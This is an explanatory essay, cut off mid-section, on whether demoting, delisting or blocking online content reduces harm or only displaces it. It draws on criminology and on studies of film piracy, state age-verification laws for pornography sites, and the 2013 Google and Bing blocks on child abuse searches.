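# Does reducing visibility reduce harm, or only move it elsewhere?

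## What reducing visibility means and how harm could move

Reducing visibility is a form of content moderation in which a company makes harmful material harder to find instead of deleting it. A search engine can push a page down its results, a social platform can show a post to fewer people, and an AI assistant can leave a source out of its answer. These measures are common, though public argument mostly concerns deletions and bans. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, found versions of them at Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Tumblr. European Union law now requires a platform to state its reasons when it removes or restricts content, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million of these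 statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025, for moderation decisions of every kind.

Critics of reducing visibility expect the audience to follow the material to another site and become worse there, while defenders expect most of the audience to lose interest. Both outcomes are plausible, and the result depends on how many people move and what they do afterwards.

### The range of measures

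*Demotion* places an item lower in search results or in a feed while leaving it available. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) gives examples from Facebook, such as a photo of someone in a sexually suggestive pose or a gory image that stops short of breaking the rules. *Filtering* goes further and hides the item by default, usually without telling its author. In 2022 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, tried filtering comments that a member had reported as hurtful and that a model predicted moderators would likely vote to remove. According to Grüning and Katsaros's *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), readers could bring these comments back by changing "Filter Comments" to "All Comments".

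*De-recommendation* keeps an item available but stops suggesting it to people who did not ask for it. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would suggest fewer videos claiming, for instance, that the earth is flat. Subscribers and people who searched could still find them. *Delisting* removes a page from a search engine's results but leaves it online. A delisted site of pirated films, for example, can still open for anyone who types its address. Tumblr once did something similar in its own search box. Users could post explicit pictures and tag them "#porn", but a search for that tag returned nothing.

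The most drastic measure is *deplatforming*, which bans a person, a community or a whole site from a service it depends on. Facebook deplatforms a person when it suspends their account, and a hosting company that drops a forum deplatforms everyone on it at once. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, put downranking and delisting among the measures that "slow" content and deplatforming among those that "remove" it. That division is sensible for a single platform, but across the whole internet a ban only makes the speaker harder to find, so bans belong in a discussion of reduced visibility.

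Whom a measure affects depends on how it reduces visibility. YouTube's engineers describe a recommender that first gathers a few hundred videos that might interest a user, then ranks them. If the company keeps a video out of the first step, the recommender will never suggest it. If the company only lowers the video's score in the second step, the video can still rank near the top for someone whose viewing history matches it closely, as Gillespie points out. A score penalty is therefore least effective for the users most interested in the material.

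### Why platforms act on borderline content

Much of this effort goes into *borderline content*, material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for demoting it in a note of 15 November 2018, "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement". The full text is in correspondence released by the Dutch health ministry, VWS (2020). Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's research had found that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more on average with content the closer it comes to the line, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. This was true of photos just short of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech.

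Zuckerberg argued that moving the line to delete more content would leave the incentive unchanged, because people who make posts for attention would crowd up against the new line as they did against the old one. If the platform instead cuts distribution more and more steeply as content nears the line, it removes the extra engagement that drew people there.

Zuckerberg's note came with two graphs, but Gillespie observes that they only look mathematical, and is not convinced by the theory of taste behind them. Some evidence from inside the industry supports Zuckerberg's claim. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence from a workshop of platform staff and academics. They cite a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality, and a 2020 one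 in which users more often rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world". The workshop's participants added that the relationship does not hold everywhere and is stronger for politics and health. Low quality is also not the same as nearness to a rule, so the claim is plausible but has never had a full public test.

Platforms also have more self-interested reasons to demote content. Staff told Gillespie in informal conversations that demotion draws fewer accusations of censorship than removal does. It also lets a platform act against material it has trouble defining, while keeping the users who like that material and the advertising revenue they bring. Meta has since loosened its moderation overall. In January 2025, Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" and dropped fact-checkers in the United States (announcement reproduced in Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*).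 But Meta kept demotion, and in the July 2025 version of its guidelines it still describes making some content "difficult to encounter for people who aren't actively trying to see it".

### Two predictions

Meta's phrase separates two sorts of people. A *casual viewer* meets the material because a feed or a results page shows it to them. A *committed seeker* will work to find it. The case for reducing visibility rests on the belief that casual viewers make up most of the audience and that small costs are enough to stop them: an extra search, an unfamiliar site, a new account. The Nextdoor switch is a small piece of evidence for this. It cost one tap, and readers used it in under 1% of the instances in which it appeared. (Many of them may not have wanted the comments, or may not have noticed the switch.)

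The contrary prediction is that harm will move elsewhere, because people who want conspiracy videos or abusive images will go on wanting them and suppliers will follow that demand. On this view, a platform that hides the material improves only its own record. Producers matter as much as viewers, because a demotion that removes the reward for provocative posts also gives producers a reason to try a site that doesn't demote them.

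Criminologists had this argument decades earlier, about burglar alarms and street lighting. They use *displacement* to mean that blocked crime moves to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. Online, suppressed activity can reappear on another site, under another hashtag, in another format or a few months later. *Migration* is displacement in which users move to another site or service.

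In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), the criminologists Clarke and Weisburd traced the belief that displacement is inevitable to the theory that crime comes from a criminal disposition. On that theory, locks and cameras can change the pattern of crime but not its amount. Clarke and Weisburd preferred to treat offenders as people who weigh effort, risk and reward, and who will switch only if the alternative offers roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. When Germany began to enforce helmet use on motorcycles, motorcycle thefts fell, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially in their place. Cars and bicycles may not have offered what the thieves liked about motorcycles.

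Clarke and Weisburd also named the opposite of displacement, *diffusion of benefits*, in which a measure's good effects spread to places, people, crimes or times it did not target. An English operator put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deck buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet, apparently because children did not know which buses had cameras. Clarke and Weisburd call this deterrence, because offenders overestimate the risk. In their other mechanism, discouragement, offenders are put off because crime seems to take more effort or bring less reward. After a British housing estate replaced some of its coin-fed gas and electricity meters, burglaries fell in other homes as well, since burglars could no longer count on finding a box of cash.

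The same thing can happen in a place that a measure does not reach. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 13*, a guide for police analysts, describes a camera at the University of Surrey that overlooked three parking lots but not a fourth, which stood behind buildings. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents in the year before the camera was installed to 65 in the year after, and they fell just as much in the fourth lot. Such benefits can fade. Drunk driving in Britain dropped steeply when the breathalyzer was introduced, then gradually rose again as drivers learned how rarely the police stopped anyone. A platform that demotes posts without disclosing the threshold might get a similar benefit from cautious authors, and might lose it once they work out the threshold.

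*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding. It found that displacement was the exception and, when it did occur, was smaller on average than the gain. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. About 26% pointed to displacement and 27% to diffusion. Reviewers coded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" either one, so these percentages show roughly how often each appeared, not how large it was. A 2014 review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures in larger areas and also found displacement uncommon.

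These findings count against the idea that displacement is inevitable, but they cannot settle whether online harm is displaced. Much of the evidence concerns physical places, where a thief has to travel and learn new ground, while an internet user can reach a rival site in seconds. Members of an online community can also move together, which burglars do not usually do. On the other hand, a user who leaves a large platform loses the recommendation system that kept serving the material, which has no real parallel in burglary.

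Clarke and Weisburd also pass on a caution from the criminologist Ken Pease that even total displacement could go undetected. If some burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to selling drugs, the rise in each crime could be too small to distinguish from its normal variation. An audience that scatters over dozens of small forums and private chat groups would be just as hard to detect.

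### A simple accounting rule

The dispute becomes clearer with a little arithmetic. Take the affected audience to be the people who would have met the material in the original place and, because of the measure, no longer do. Set the harm connected with them beforehand at 1. Now suppose that a share *m* of them migrates and that each migrant's harm is multiplied by *k*. A value of *k* above 1 means *intensification*, an increase in the activity or harmfulness of those who move. Let *b* stand for *spillover*, the harm that migrants bring to people at the new site or carry back to the old one, as a fraction of the original harm. Then

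harm left = *m* × *k* + *b*

and the measure helps only if the result is below 1. The sum is the *net harm*, harm added up over every place where the activity occurs.

Two invented examples show how much the result depends on the migration rate, *m*. In the first, a platform hides a forum from 1,000 people, and 15% of them migrate and become three times as harmful, with no spillover. The remaining harm is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 of the original, a fall of 55%. In the second, 40% migrate and everything else stays the same. The remaining harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times the original, a rise of 20%. With *k* at 3 and no spillover, the break-even migration rate is one third.

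In both examples, a visitor to the new site would find a crowd three times as bad as the old one, and the forum's harm would be gone from the original platform. So a journalist who reports that the exiles have become more extreme and a company that reports a steep drop in harmful views may both be right, but neither has given the figure that would show whether total harm fell.

The rule's *k* is also easy to mismeasure. Suppose, in a third invented case, that the 150 people who migrate were the most harmful of the original 1,000, already caused 45% of the harm, and behave as before after the move. The remaining harm is again 0.45 of the original, and the average member of the new site is three times as harmful as the average member of the old one. A researcher who compares the two averages will mistake this selection for intensification. Telling them apart requires following the same individuals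 across the move.

Diffusion of benefits fits into the rule as a negative *b*, for example when nearby forums clean up for fear of the same treatment. Newcomers are harder to account for. A visible forum attracts new members, and people who would have found it next year cannot follow it to a new address if they have never heard of it. Counting only existing members leaves these people out and so tends to overstate *m*.

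### Four ways to estimate the effect

To estimate any of these numbers, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Gillespie argues that this problem is especially bad for visibility, because a post's audience tomorrow depends on who sees it today, so no post has a "normal" reach to use as a baseline. The studies in later sections get around this problem in four ways.

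In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who gets the measure. Nextdoor, for instance, hid offensive comments from a random half of the users it enrolled and showed them to the other half. Because the two groups differ only by chance, a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the measure. This is the most trustworthy design for measuring effects on the platform, but it is weak at detecting displacement. If a user goes elsewhere for the same material, the trial records at most that they visit less.

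An *interrupted time series* needs no comparison group. The researcher takes many measurements before the intervention, projects their trend forward, and checks whether later measurements depart from it. Anything else that happened in the same week, such as an election or a change in the law, can cause the same departure.

*Difference-in-differences* guards against that by adding a comparison group that the measure did not apply to. In an invented example, if posts by a banned forum's members fall from 100 a day to 60 while posts by similar users elsewhere fall from 100 to 90, the estimated effect is a fall of 30 rather than 40. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure.

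Sometimes no single group is similar enough to the affected group to serve as a comparison. A *synthetic control* is a weighted blend of several groups, chosen to track the affected group closely before the measure. A researcher studying a country that blocks pirate sites might find that a blend of 60% of one neighbor and 40% of another reproduces the country's earlier traffic, and then estimate the effect from the gap that opens after the block. If the blend fits the earlier period badly, the gap is a poor estimate of the effect.

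Displacement can bias the last two designs, making the measure look more effective than it is. Suppose thefts fall by 30 in a protected area and rise by 15 in the comparison area because the thieves have moved there. Difference-in-differences gives a benefit of 45, when the true net benefit is 15. Diffusion, in which the benefit spreads to the comparison area, makes the measure look less effective than it is. When London Underground stations got cameras, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations. Clarke and Weisburd note that the evaluators treated this as a coincidence that complicated their comparison, but it may have been part of the cameras' benefit.

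### Views, searches and posts are not harm

Even a perfectly designed study can only estimate effects on what the researcher measured, which is usually something a server logs. The second Nextdoor trial removed 95% of the views of offensive posts, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change on thirteen other measures, including how much offensive content people posted. The trial was therefore a large success if the harm lies in reading insults, but it showed no improvement if the harm lies in neighbors insulting each other.

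A fall in searches for a banned term is also hard to interpret. Interest may have dropped, or users may have agreed on a new word, and the total always includes journalists and worried parents. Counts of harmful posts depend on the tool that labels them. Many researchers use Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for being rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. A polite post that gives out a victim's home address could easily score low.

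For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues treat engagement, quality scores and survey answers separately. They conclude that changes in ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Effects can also reverse over time. When Facebook switched off several quality signals for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years, so a four-week study would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

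Some views also do more harm than others. If someone has put a woman's face into a pornographic video, a drop from 10,000 views to 100 is little comfort to her if her coworkers are among those who still see it.

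## Pirated films and age-checked pornography: when some sites are hidden and others are not

In October 2014 Google announced that it would push notorious piracy sites further down its search results. A writer at the technology site ExtremeTech argued that people who want to pirate something will do it "even if they have to click through a couple of pages of search ...". The blog Techdirt had made a similar argument in 2013, saying that someone who types a song title followed by "mp3" wants a free download, so putting Amazon at the top of the page won't turn them into a buyer. Both arguments assume that nearly everyone who searches for pirated material is determined to find it.

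Since August 2012, Google has demoted sites that attract large numbers of valid copyright removal notices. By 2018 it had demoted 65,000 sites, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Downranks 65,000 Pirate Sites in Search Results*, a little under 4% of the 1.8 million domain names that copyright holders had reported. TorrentFreak (2016) quotes Google's finding that demoted sites lost an average of 89% of their traffic from Google Search. That is a large drop, but it does not show whether piracy fell. The missing visitors may have bought the film, used another search engine, typed in an address they already knew, or clicked on one of the many reported sites that Google had not demoted. Some sites also tried to avoid the penalty through redirect schemes, which Google was acting against by 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Strengthens The Pirate (DMCA) Penalty Algorithm* (2022).

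### An experiment with pirate links

Researchers must follow people until they have the film to learn what the missing visitors do. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, did this with their own search engine. A survey company recruited Americans who picked a film they wanted to watch from a list of 50. The researchers gave each participant a $20 prepaid card and asked them to find the film online, starting with that search engine. Participants kept the film and any leftover money.

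The engine fetched 100 results from a major search engine and displayed them ten to a page. Each participant saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first left the results unaltered. In the second, legal links such as Amazon and iTunes replaced every pirate link on the first page and took the top three places on each later page. The third did the reverse, favoring pirate links over legal ones. The disfavored links could still appear on later pages, so they were demoted rather than delisted.

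Of the 632 people who saw the task, 235 completed it, and the results come from the 196 who also filled in the final questionnaire. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 234 people aged 18 to 25 who were in college or had at least two years of college education. For this group, they added two milder versions that changed only the top three links on the first page.

| Search results shown | General sample: got the film legally | Students: got the film legally |
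|---|---|---|
| Legal links strongly promoted | 94% | 92% |
| Legal links mildly promoted | not tested | 76% |
| Unaltered | 80% | 62% |
| Pirate links mildly promoted | not tested | 48% |
| Pirate links strongly promoted | 57% | 39% |

In the general sample, piracy fell from 20% to under 6% when legal links came first and rose to 43% when pirate links came first. Among students, the piracy rates followed the expected order, but the two mild versions each differed from the unaltered one by only about 14 percentage points. With fewer than 50 people in each group, differences that size could be due to chance.

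These totals may not answer the sceptics' objection, because the people who switched may never have cared where the film came from and simply clicked on whatever was at the top. The most important result therefore concerns people whose first query suggested that they meant to pirate, because it contained the name of a pirate site or words such as "download", "stream" or "full movie". They typed that query before seeing any results, so the ranking cannot have affected who is in this group. Across the two experiments, 4 of the 25 people in this group who saw unaltered results got the film legally, compared with 25 of the 31 who saw the strongly promoted legal links.

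Would-be pirates did not switch at once. In the first experiment, they ran about four searches each when legal links came first, compared with two and a half when results were unaltered. ExtremeTech was right that they would make some extra effort, but it misjudged how much. A weaker demotion, which changed only the top three links, had much less effect, and 10 of the 14 students who intended to pirate still did.

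The groups are tiny, and typing "stream" may not be enough to make someone "committed". Sivan and colleagues therefore also sorted people by past behavior. Among those who had watched two or more films through torrents or other free sources in the previous year, the shift was smaller but still substantial. With unaltered results, 15 of 31 got the film legally, compared with 22 of 28 when legal links were strongly promoted.

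The $20 card is a more serious worry. The researchers reply that every group received it, so it cannot explain a difference between groups. This is a good defense of the finding that ranking matters, but a weaker one of the size of the effect. Legal copies cost about $10 on average, and a person with $20 of someone else's money will probably give up on a free copy sooner than a person paying out of their own pocket. A third experiment paid 666 people only $1.50 each and found a similar pattern, but those participants merely named the source they would have used. (It also tried a label warning that a page might contain infringing material. The label had no detectable effect, so telling people that a link was illegal did less than moving it.)

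No one observed what participants did the following week, either. A regular pirate who finds a good site can bookmark it and no longer depend on the ranking. Participants also self-reported where they got the film, and some may have been reluctant to admit piracy.

The legal version replaced pirate links with legal ones, so the study can't show how much of the change came from hiding the pirate links and how much from offering an alternative. If the pirate links had been replaced with film reviews, more people might have kept looking.

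### Blocking one site or fifty-three

Blocking is harsher than demotion. A court orders internet providers not to connect their customers to a site, which stays online for everyone else. Customers can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another place. British courts ordered the six largest providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the three waves.

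The blocks covered nearly the whole country, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The researchers instead adapted difference-in-differences to compare heavy and light users of the blocked site, since a block greatly disrupts heavy users and doesn't affect non-users. The estimated effect is how much more heavy users changed their habits than light users did once the block began. The data came from a company that pays people to let software log the sites they visit, including visits made through a VPN.

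Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 produced no lasting rise in visits to paid streaming services, but visits to other torrent sites and to VPN services increased. Among the people who had used The Pirate Bay most, monthly visits to it fell from 231 per person to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Danaher and colleagues interpret this as pirates finding other routes to the same films. That fairly describes where people went, but the rise in visits to other torrent sites was much smaller than the fall in visits to The Pirate Bay. One visit can lead to many downloads, so the gap does not show that piracy fell by a similar amount. It does suggest that displacement may have been incomplete even here.

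The larger waves of blocking had different results. After the 2013 blocks, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid streaming services 8% more than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 blocks, the increase was between 7% and 12%, and visits to unblocked pirate sites fell, although they had already been declining. The gains were small in absolute terms. The 2014 increase amounted to one additional viewing session per affected person every four to six months.

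Blocking some pirate sites can reduce visits to others that remain unblocked. Many films sit on cyberlockers, which are file-storage sites, and users find them through separate sites that list the links. When the 2013 blocks removed some of these directories, visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell but visits to unblocked torrent sites did not. Fear of the law should have reduced both, so Danaher and colleagues infer that the blocks worked by making films harder to find. That explanation depends on searching taking effort, and an AI assistant could do the searching for the user.

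Legal streaming also became better known between 2012 and 2014, while the number of blocked sites was changing. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, a few months before the Pirate Bay block, when paid streaming was still new. By the later waves, people blocked from a pirate site had fewer familiar alternatives and a better-known legal service. The comparison cannot fully separate these two causes. It also stops three months after each wave, which may be too soon for people to have found and learned to trust new pirate sites.

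Other evidence reviewed by Danaher and colleagues fits the general pattern. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay led to no lasting fall in piracy, and when the German authorities shut Kino.to, a popular directory of links, new directories replaced it. But digital film revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5% after Megaupload, which had stored the files themselves, was closed. One company's campaign to remove pirated e-books and delist them from search engines raised sales of the affected titles by 15%. The evidence on legal viewing is less consistent. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a later study in which blocking reduced internet traffic, presumably from piracy, but did not necessarily increase the use of paid video services.

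The search experiment and the British study both belong to a Carnegie Mellon University initiative that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' lobby. Smith and Telang co-wrote both papers, and Danaher regularly consults for entertainment firms. According to both papers, the funder had no oversight or editorial control. The studios would hardly have chosen the 2012 result, and random assignment leaves less room for a researcher's preferences to influence the answer. Still, an independent repetition of the search experiment, with people spending their own money over several months, would be more useful than further argument about motives. Google also had an interest in its 89% figure, because it was resisting calls to remove pirate sites from its results altogether.

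### Age checks that only some sites apply

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults, and 24 more US states have followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked access from almost every other state that passed a law. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic with much the same free videos, ignored the laws and stayed open, so the laws in effect hid only one of two similar sites.

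*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends data on the popularity of search terms in each state. It compared states that had age-verification laws with synthetic controls built from states that didn't. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the level the controls predicted, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it and searches for "vpn" were 23.6% above it. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same figures.

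The 51% and 48.1% figures are each relative to that term's own starting level, and Google Trends gives no absolute numbers, so comparing them cannot show whether almost everybody moved. Searches are also a poor measure of visits after a switch, because someone who has learned the name of a new site may go straight to it. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%, which could mean more interest or more people looking for a replacement. Lang and colleagues think that total consumption probably fell, but they cannot tell from their data by how much.

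*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, June 2026) uses a better measure than Google Trends. It draws on browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers, including the minutes spent on each site. The records assign each device to its owner's home area, so a person in Texas who uses a VPN to appear to be in California is still counted in Texas, whereas Google Trends would leave that person out of the Texas figures.

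For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites, the researchers found that:

- 50 had been on sites that never complied, so the laws did not touch them;
- 30 continued on complying sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved from complying sites to non-complying ones;
- 10 stopped.

So 40 of the 50 hours that the laws could practically affect continued in some form. The 30 hours attributed to VPN use are an inference, because the records do not flag VPN use and the researchers counted whatever time remained on complying sites. Some of that time could be visits to a page announcing the block, though they argue that this was a small part.

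Critics had also warned that these laws would drive people to obscure and more dangerous sites. Brown and colleagues checked this using data on more than 200,000 pornography sites and found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and another large site, XNXX.

The laws exist to protect children, but these findings describe adults, because the browsing company collects no data on devices that belong to minors. The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which might mean that teenagers would get around the laws too. Yet on home computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without. The records also omit private browsing, which probably accounts for much pornography use, and the analysis follows people for only about two months after a block.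 The 10% fall in adult viewing is therefore weak evidence about whether the laws protected children.

### How close the substitute is

The film searchers and the pornography viewers probably behaved differently more because of the alternatives available to them than because of how determined they were. Most of the would-be pirates in the search experiment seem to have wanted a particular film, and a legal copy was one click away. They also already had the money to pay for it. When the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, the closest replacement was another torrent site with many of the same files, also free. People locked out of Pornhub could use XVideos, which was free and required no identification, or get back into Pornhub with a VPN.

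In the study by Lang and colleagues, Louisiana was the only state whose system let people prove their age without revealing their identity to the site, and Pornhub stayed open there. Even so, searches for Pornhub fell and searches for XVideos rose much as they did elsewhere. A fairly mild inconvenience was enough to move people to an equivalent site that imposed none.

This complicates the distinction between casual viewers and committed seekers, because the same person can be either, depending on the alternatives. The alternatives also affect *k*, the harm multiplier in the accounting rule. *k* is zero for a migrant who switches from piracy to Netflix, because the harm being counted is unpaid copying, and about 1 for a migrant who switches to another torrent site.

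Comparing these cases suggests that it matters how close the substitute is, but nobody has deliberately varied this. The cases also differ in price, legal risk and the kind of measure. One test would be to look at material with no lawful version, such as child sexual abuse images, which a search engine can hide but can't replace with a legal copy.

The value of *k* for pornography is unknown. Brown and colleagues note that Pornhub had earlier removed every video from unverified uploaders, after a newspaper column about child abuse material on the site. If the sites that gained viewers were less careful about what they hosted, some of the 10 hours of viewing that moved may have become more harmful, and counting minutes would not show that change.

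## Searches for child sexual abuse material after Google and Bing blocked them

The would-be pirates in the film experiment may have switched mainly because a legal copy was one click away. If so, hiding child sexual abuse material should work less well, because it has no legal version and more of the people who want it should look elsewhere. Researchers could check this after Google and Microsoft blocked searches for the material in 2013.

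### What the companies changed

In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, called on Google and Microsoft to act. They presented their measures in Downing Street on 18 November, and the UK government's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street* lists them. Google had stopped abuse material from appearing in the results of 100,000 different searches worldwide and planned to extend the change to 159 languages. Microsoft had done the same on Bing for a list of terms from the National Crime Agency. Both companies also delisted known material and stopped autocomplete from suggesting searches that led to it, a form of de-recommendation. For 13,000 search terms, Google displayed a warning about the consequences and pointed users to a charity that could help them stop.

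Several specialists expected the blocks to achieve little. Jim Gamble, a former head of Britain's Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, said of offenders, "They don't go on to Google to search for images." The Associated Press's *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (2013) quotes him as saying that they used peer-to-peer networks, in which people copy files directly from each other's computers. Christian Berg, who ran a company whose software traces abuse images, predicted in IT Pro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* that blocking would "deter some of the curious, but will ultimately drive criminals elsewhere".

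Gamble and Berg were both sceptical, but Gamble's claim implies that few such searches took place on Google to begin with, while Berg's implies that searches would fall on Google and rise elsewhere. Abbany (2013) reported in *No light on the darknet* that John Carr, who advised the British government on children's online safety, supported the blocking but called it a "huge experiment".

### A fall of 67%

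Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used Google Trends and similar tools available outside the companies to measure how searches changed. Steel compared 72 English phrases that people used almost entirely to look for abuse material with 100 phrases for adult pornography. From July 2013 to the following summer, Google searches for the abuse phrases fell by 67%. Searches for the adult phrases held steady, so a general drop in searches for sexual material cannot explain the fall.

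Steel then checked Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, which had not introduced similar blocking. Searches for the same phrases there did not change. Google handles far more English-language searches than Yandex, so if even a small fraction of the missing searches had moved to Yandex, searches for those phrases there should have jumped. A mass move to Yandex is therefore very unlikely, and a move to some other ordinary search engine also seems less likely.

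The comparison does not cover peer-to-peer networks or the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who its users are. Steel acknowledges that people may have moved to both. Later research cannot show whether they did. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 110 million dark-web search sessions and found that 11.1% sought abuse material, but there is no matching figure from before the blocking. It also estimates that about a fifth of dark-web sites shared such material between 2018 and 2023, compared with 17.6% in a 2013 survey by other researchers. The two shares are similar, but the methods differed, and the same share of a larger network would mean more material.

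Some people had apparently left Google before the blocking began. Steel found that people in the United States were 33 times as likely to search for abuse material on Yandex as their overall use of the site would predict, compared with 2.4 times for adult pornography. The number of searches for abuse material on Yandex was stable before and after July 2013, so the blocking probably did not send these people there. They seem to have been committed seekers already using a service that did not filter its results.

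Gamble may have been right about this group, which a police specialist would be most likely to encounter, but he was wrong about searchers in general. More than a decade later, Google was still showing its warning for about 20 million queries a month, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Some of those queries were innocent, such as those from people following a news story.

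It is less clear why searches fell in 2013. The companies hid results, removed suggestions and displayed warnings in the same period, so Steel could not separate the effects. Each person may also have made fewer searches, because there were no suggested searches to click and less reason to refine a search that had failed. The number of people searching may therefore have fallen by less than the 67% fall in searches.

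The timing also raises doubt, because the fall began in July, when Cameron's demand made international headlines and Microsoft started showing warnings on Bing in Britain, but the companies did not announce the full measures until November. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had also begun in June. Fear of being caught could have led people to stop making illegal searches on Google while they continued making legal ones, the pattern Steel found. Those people may have given up, or they may have switched to tools that hid their identity.

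Searchers could also have changed their vocabulary. About a fifth of the most popular phrases in 2014 differed from those Steel had found in 2009. Steel compiled the new list after the blocking, so it should include replacements closely associated with the older phrases, but it could miss entirely separate slang.

In the accounting rule, *m* is the share of Google's former searchers who migrated, and nobody knows how large it is. The value of *k* could be well above 1, because someone who joins a trading network may find much more material there than a search engine showed them, and may begin to share it.

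Existing searchers are also only part of the audience. About half of the users of abuse material who answered a survey by Nurmi and colleagues said they first saw it by accident, and 65% said they were under 18 at the time. But Steel found little evidence that people come across it by accident, and offenders have a motive to say they did. If some of these accounts are true, removing the material from ordinary search results may prevent some people from starting to use it. Neither the Google nor the Yandex figures could measure this effect.

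### What a warning does by itself

A randomized trial can isolate the effect of a warning, but researchers cannot offer participants real abuse material. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake website. Of the people who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who first read that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and 38% of those who also saw an animation. The warnings stopped roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have tried to enter. People looking for something they know to be illegal may be harder to stop.

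Google's evaluation studied real searches. Until February 2025, the box at the top of its results page mostly told people how to report illegal material. Google worked with ten outside experts to redesign the box so that it emphasized the consequences of looking for abuse material and linked to confidential help. Umbach and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare nine countries that got the new box with five European countries where Google filtered the results but showed no box. Their sample contained 696,653 sessions from the first group and 371,673 from the second. Each session included at least one query that Google had classified as seeking abuse material.

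Compared with the old box, the new one reduced the share of sessions with a second such query by 3.8 percentage points. In European countries alone, the estimated reduction was 5.6 points. The researchers abandoned a third comparison, between languages within the same countries, because the two groups had already been following different trends.

An arrest that dominated the news in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, distorted the results for two weeks. Many people apparently searched for the story once and stopped, which made the comparison group look less persistent than usual. This shows how hard it is for a company to tell an offender from a curious newspaper reader by their queries.

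The 3.8 points measure the difference between two warnings. The study does not estimate the effect of a warning compared with no warning, because it used the countries without a box only to show how behavior was changing anyway. It also follows people for only one search session. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who gave up looks the same in Google's logs as someone who left to continue on the dark web. Three of the authors work at Google, others work for organizations that run the help services in the box, and Google does not release the logs for outsiders to check. The small reported effect is some reassurance that they did not exaggerate it.

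An evaluation at Pornhub appears to show a much larger effect. Since February 2021, the site has shown users in Britain a warning when their searches suggest an interest in abuse material, and it added a simple chatbot in March 2022. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined about 2.2 million sessions in which the warning appeared. In almost 82% of them, the user did not make another such search.

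That percentage includes people who would have searched once and stopped anyway. The evaluators had no data from before the warning, so they could not work out how many people stopped because of it. They also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who searched once on each of five devices could appear as five people who stopped.

The evidence on the chatbot is a little better, because Pornhub switched it off for four weeks. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, and 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running. In July 2023, with the chatbot off, the share was 0.088%. This suggests the chatbot helped slightly, but the measurements are a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before July 2023.

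Pornhub's users could also watch legal pornography instead. People who began by searching for abuse material usually stayed on the site after the warning and watched about as many videos as other warned users. For a person who settles for legal pornography, *k* is zero. But Scanlan and colleagues could not see whether the same people later looked for abuse material on another site.

### Whether offering help changes demand

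Hiding search results closes only one route to the material. Successful treatment would reduce a person's viewing by every route, including those nobody can measure, so displacement would matter much less.

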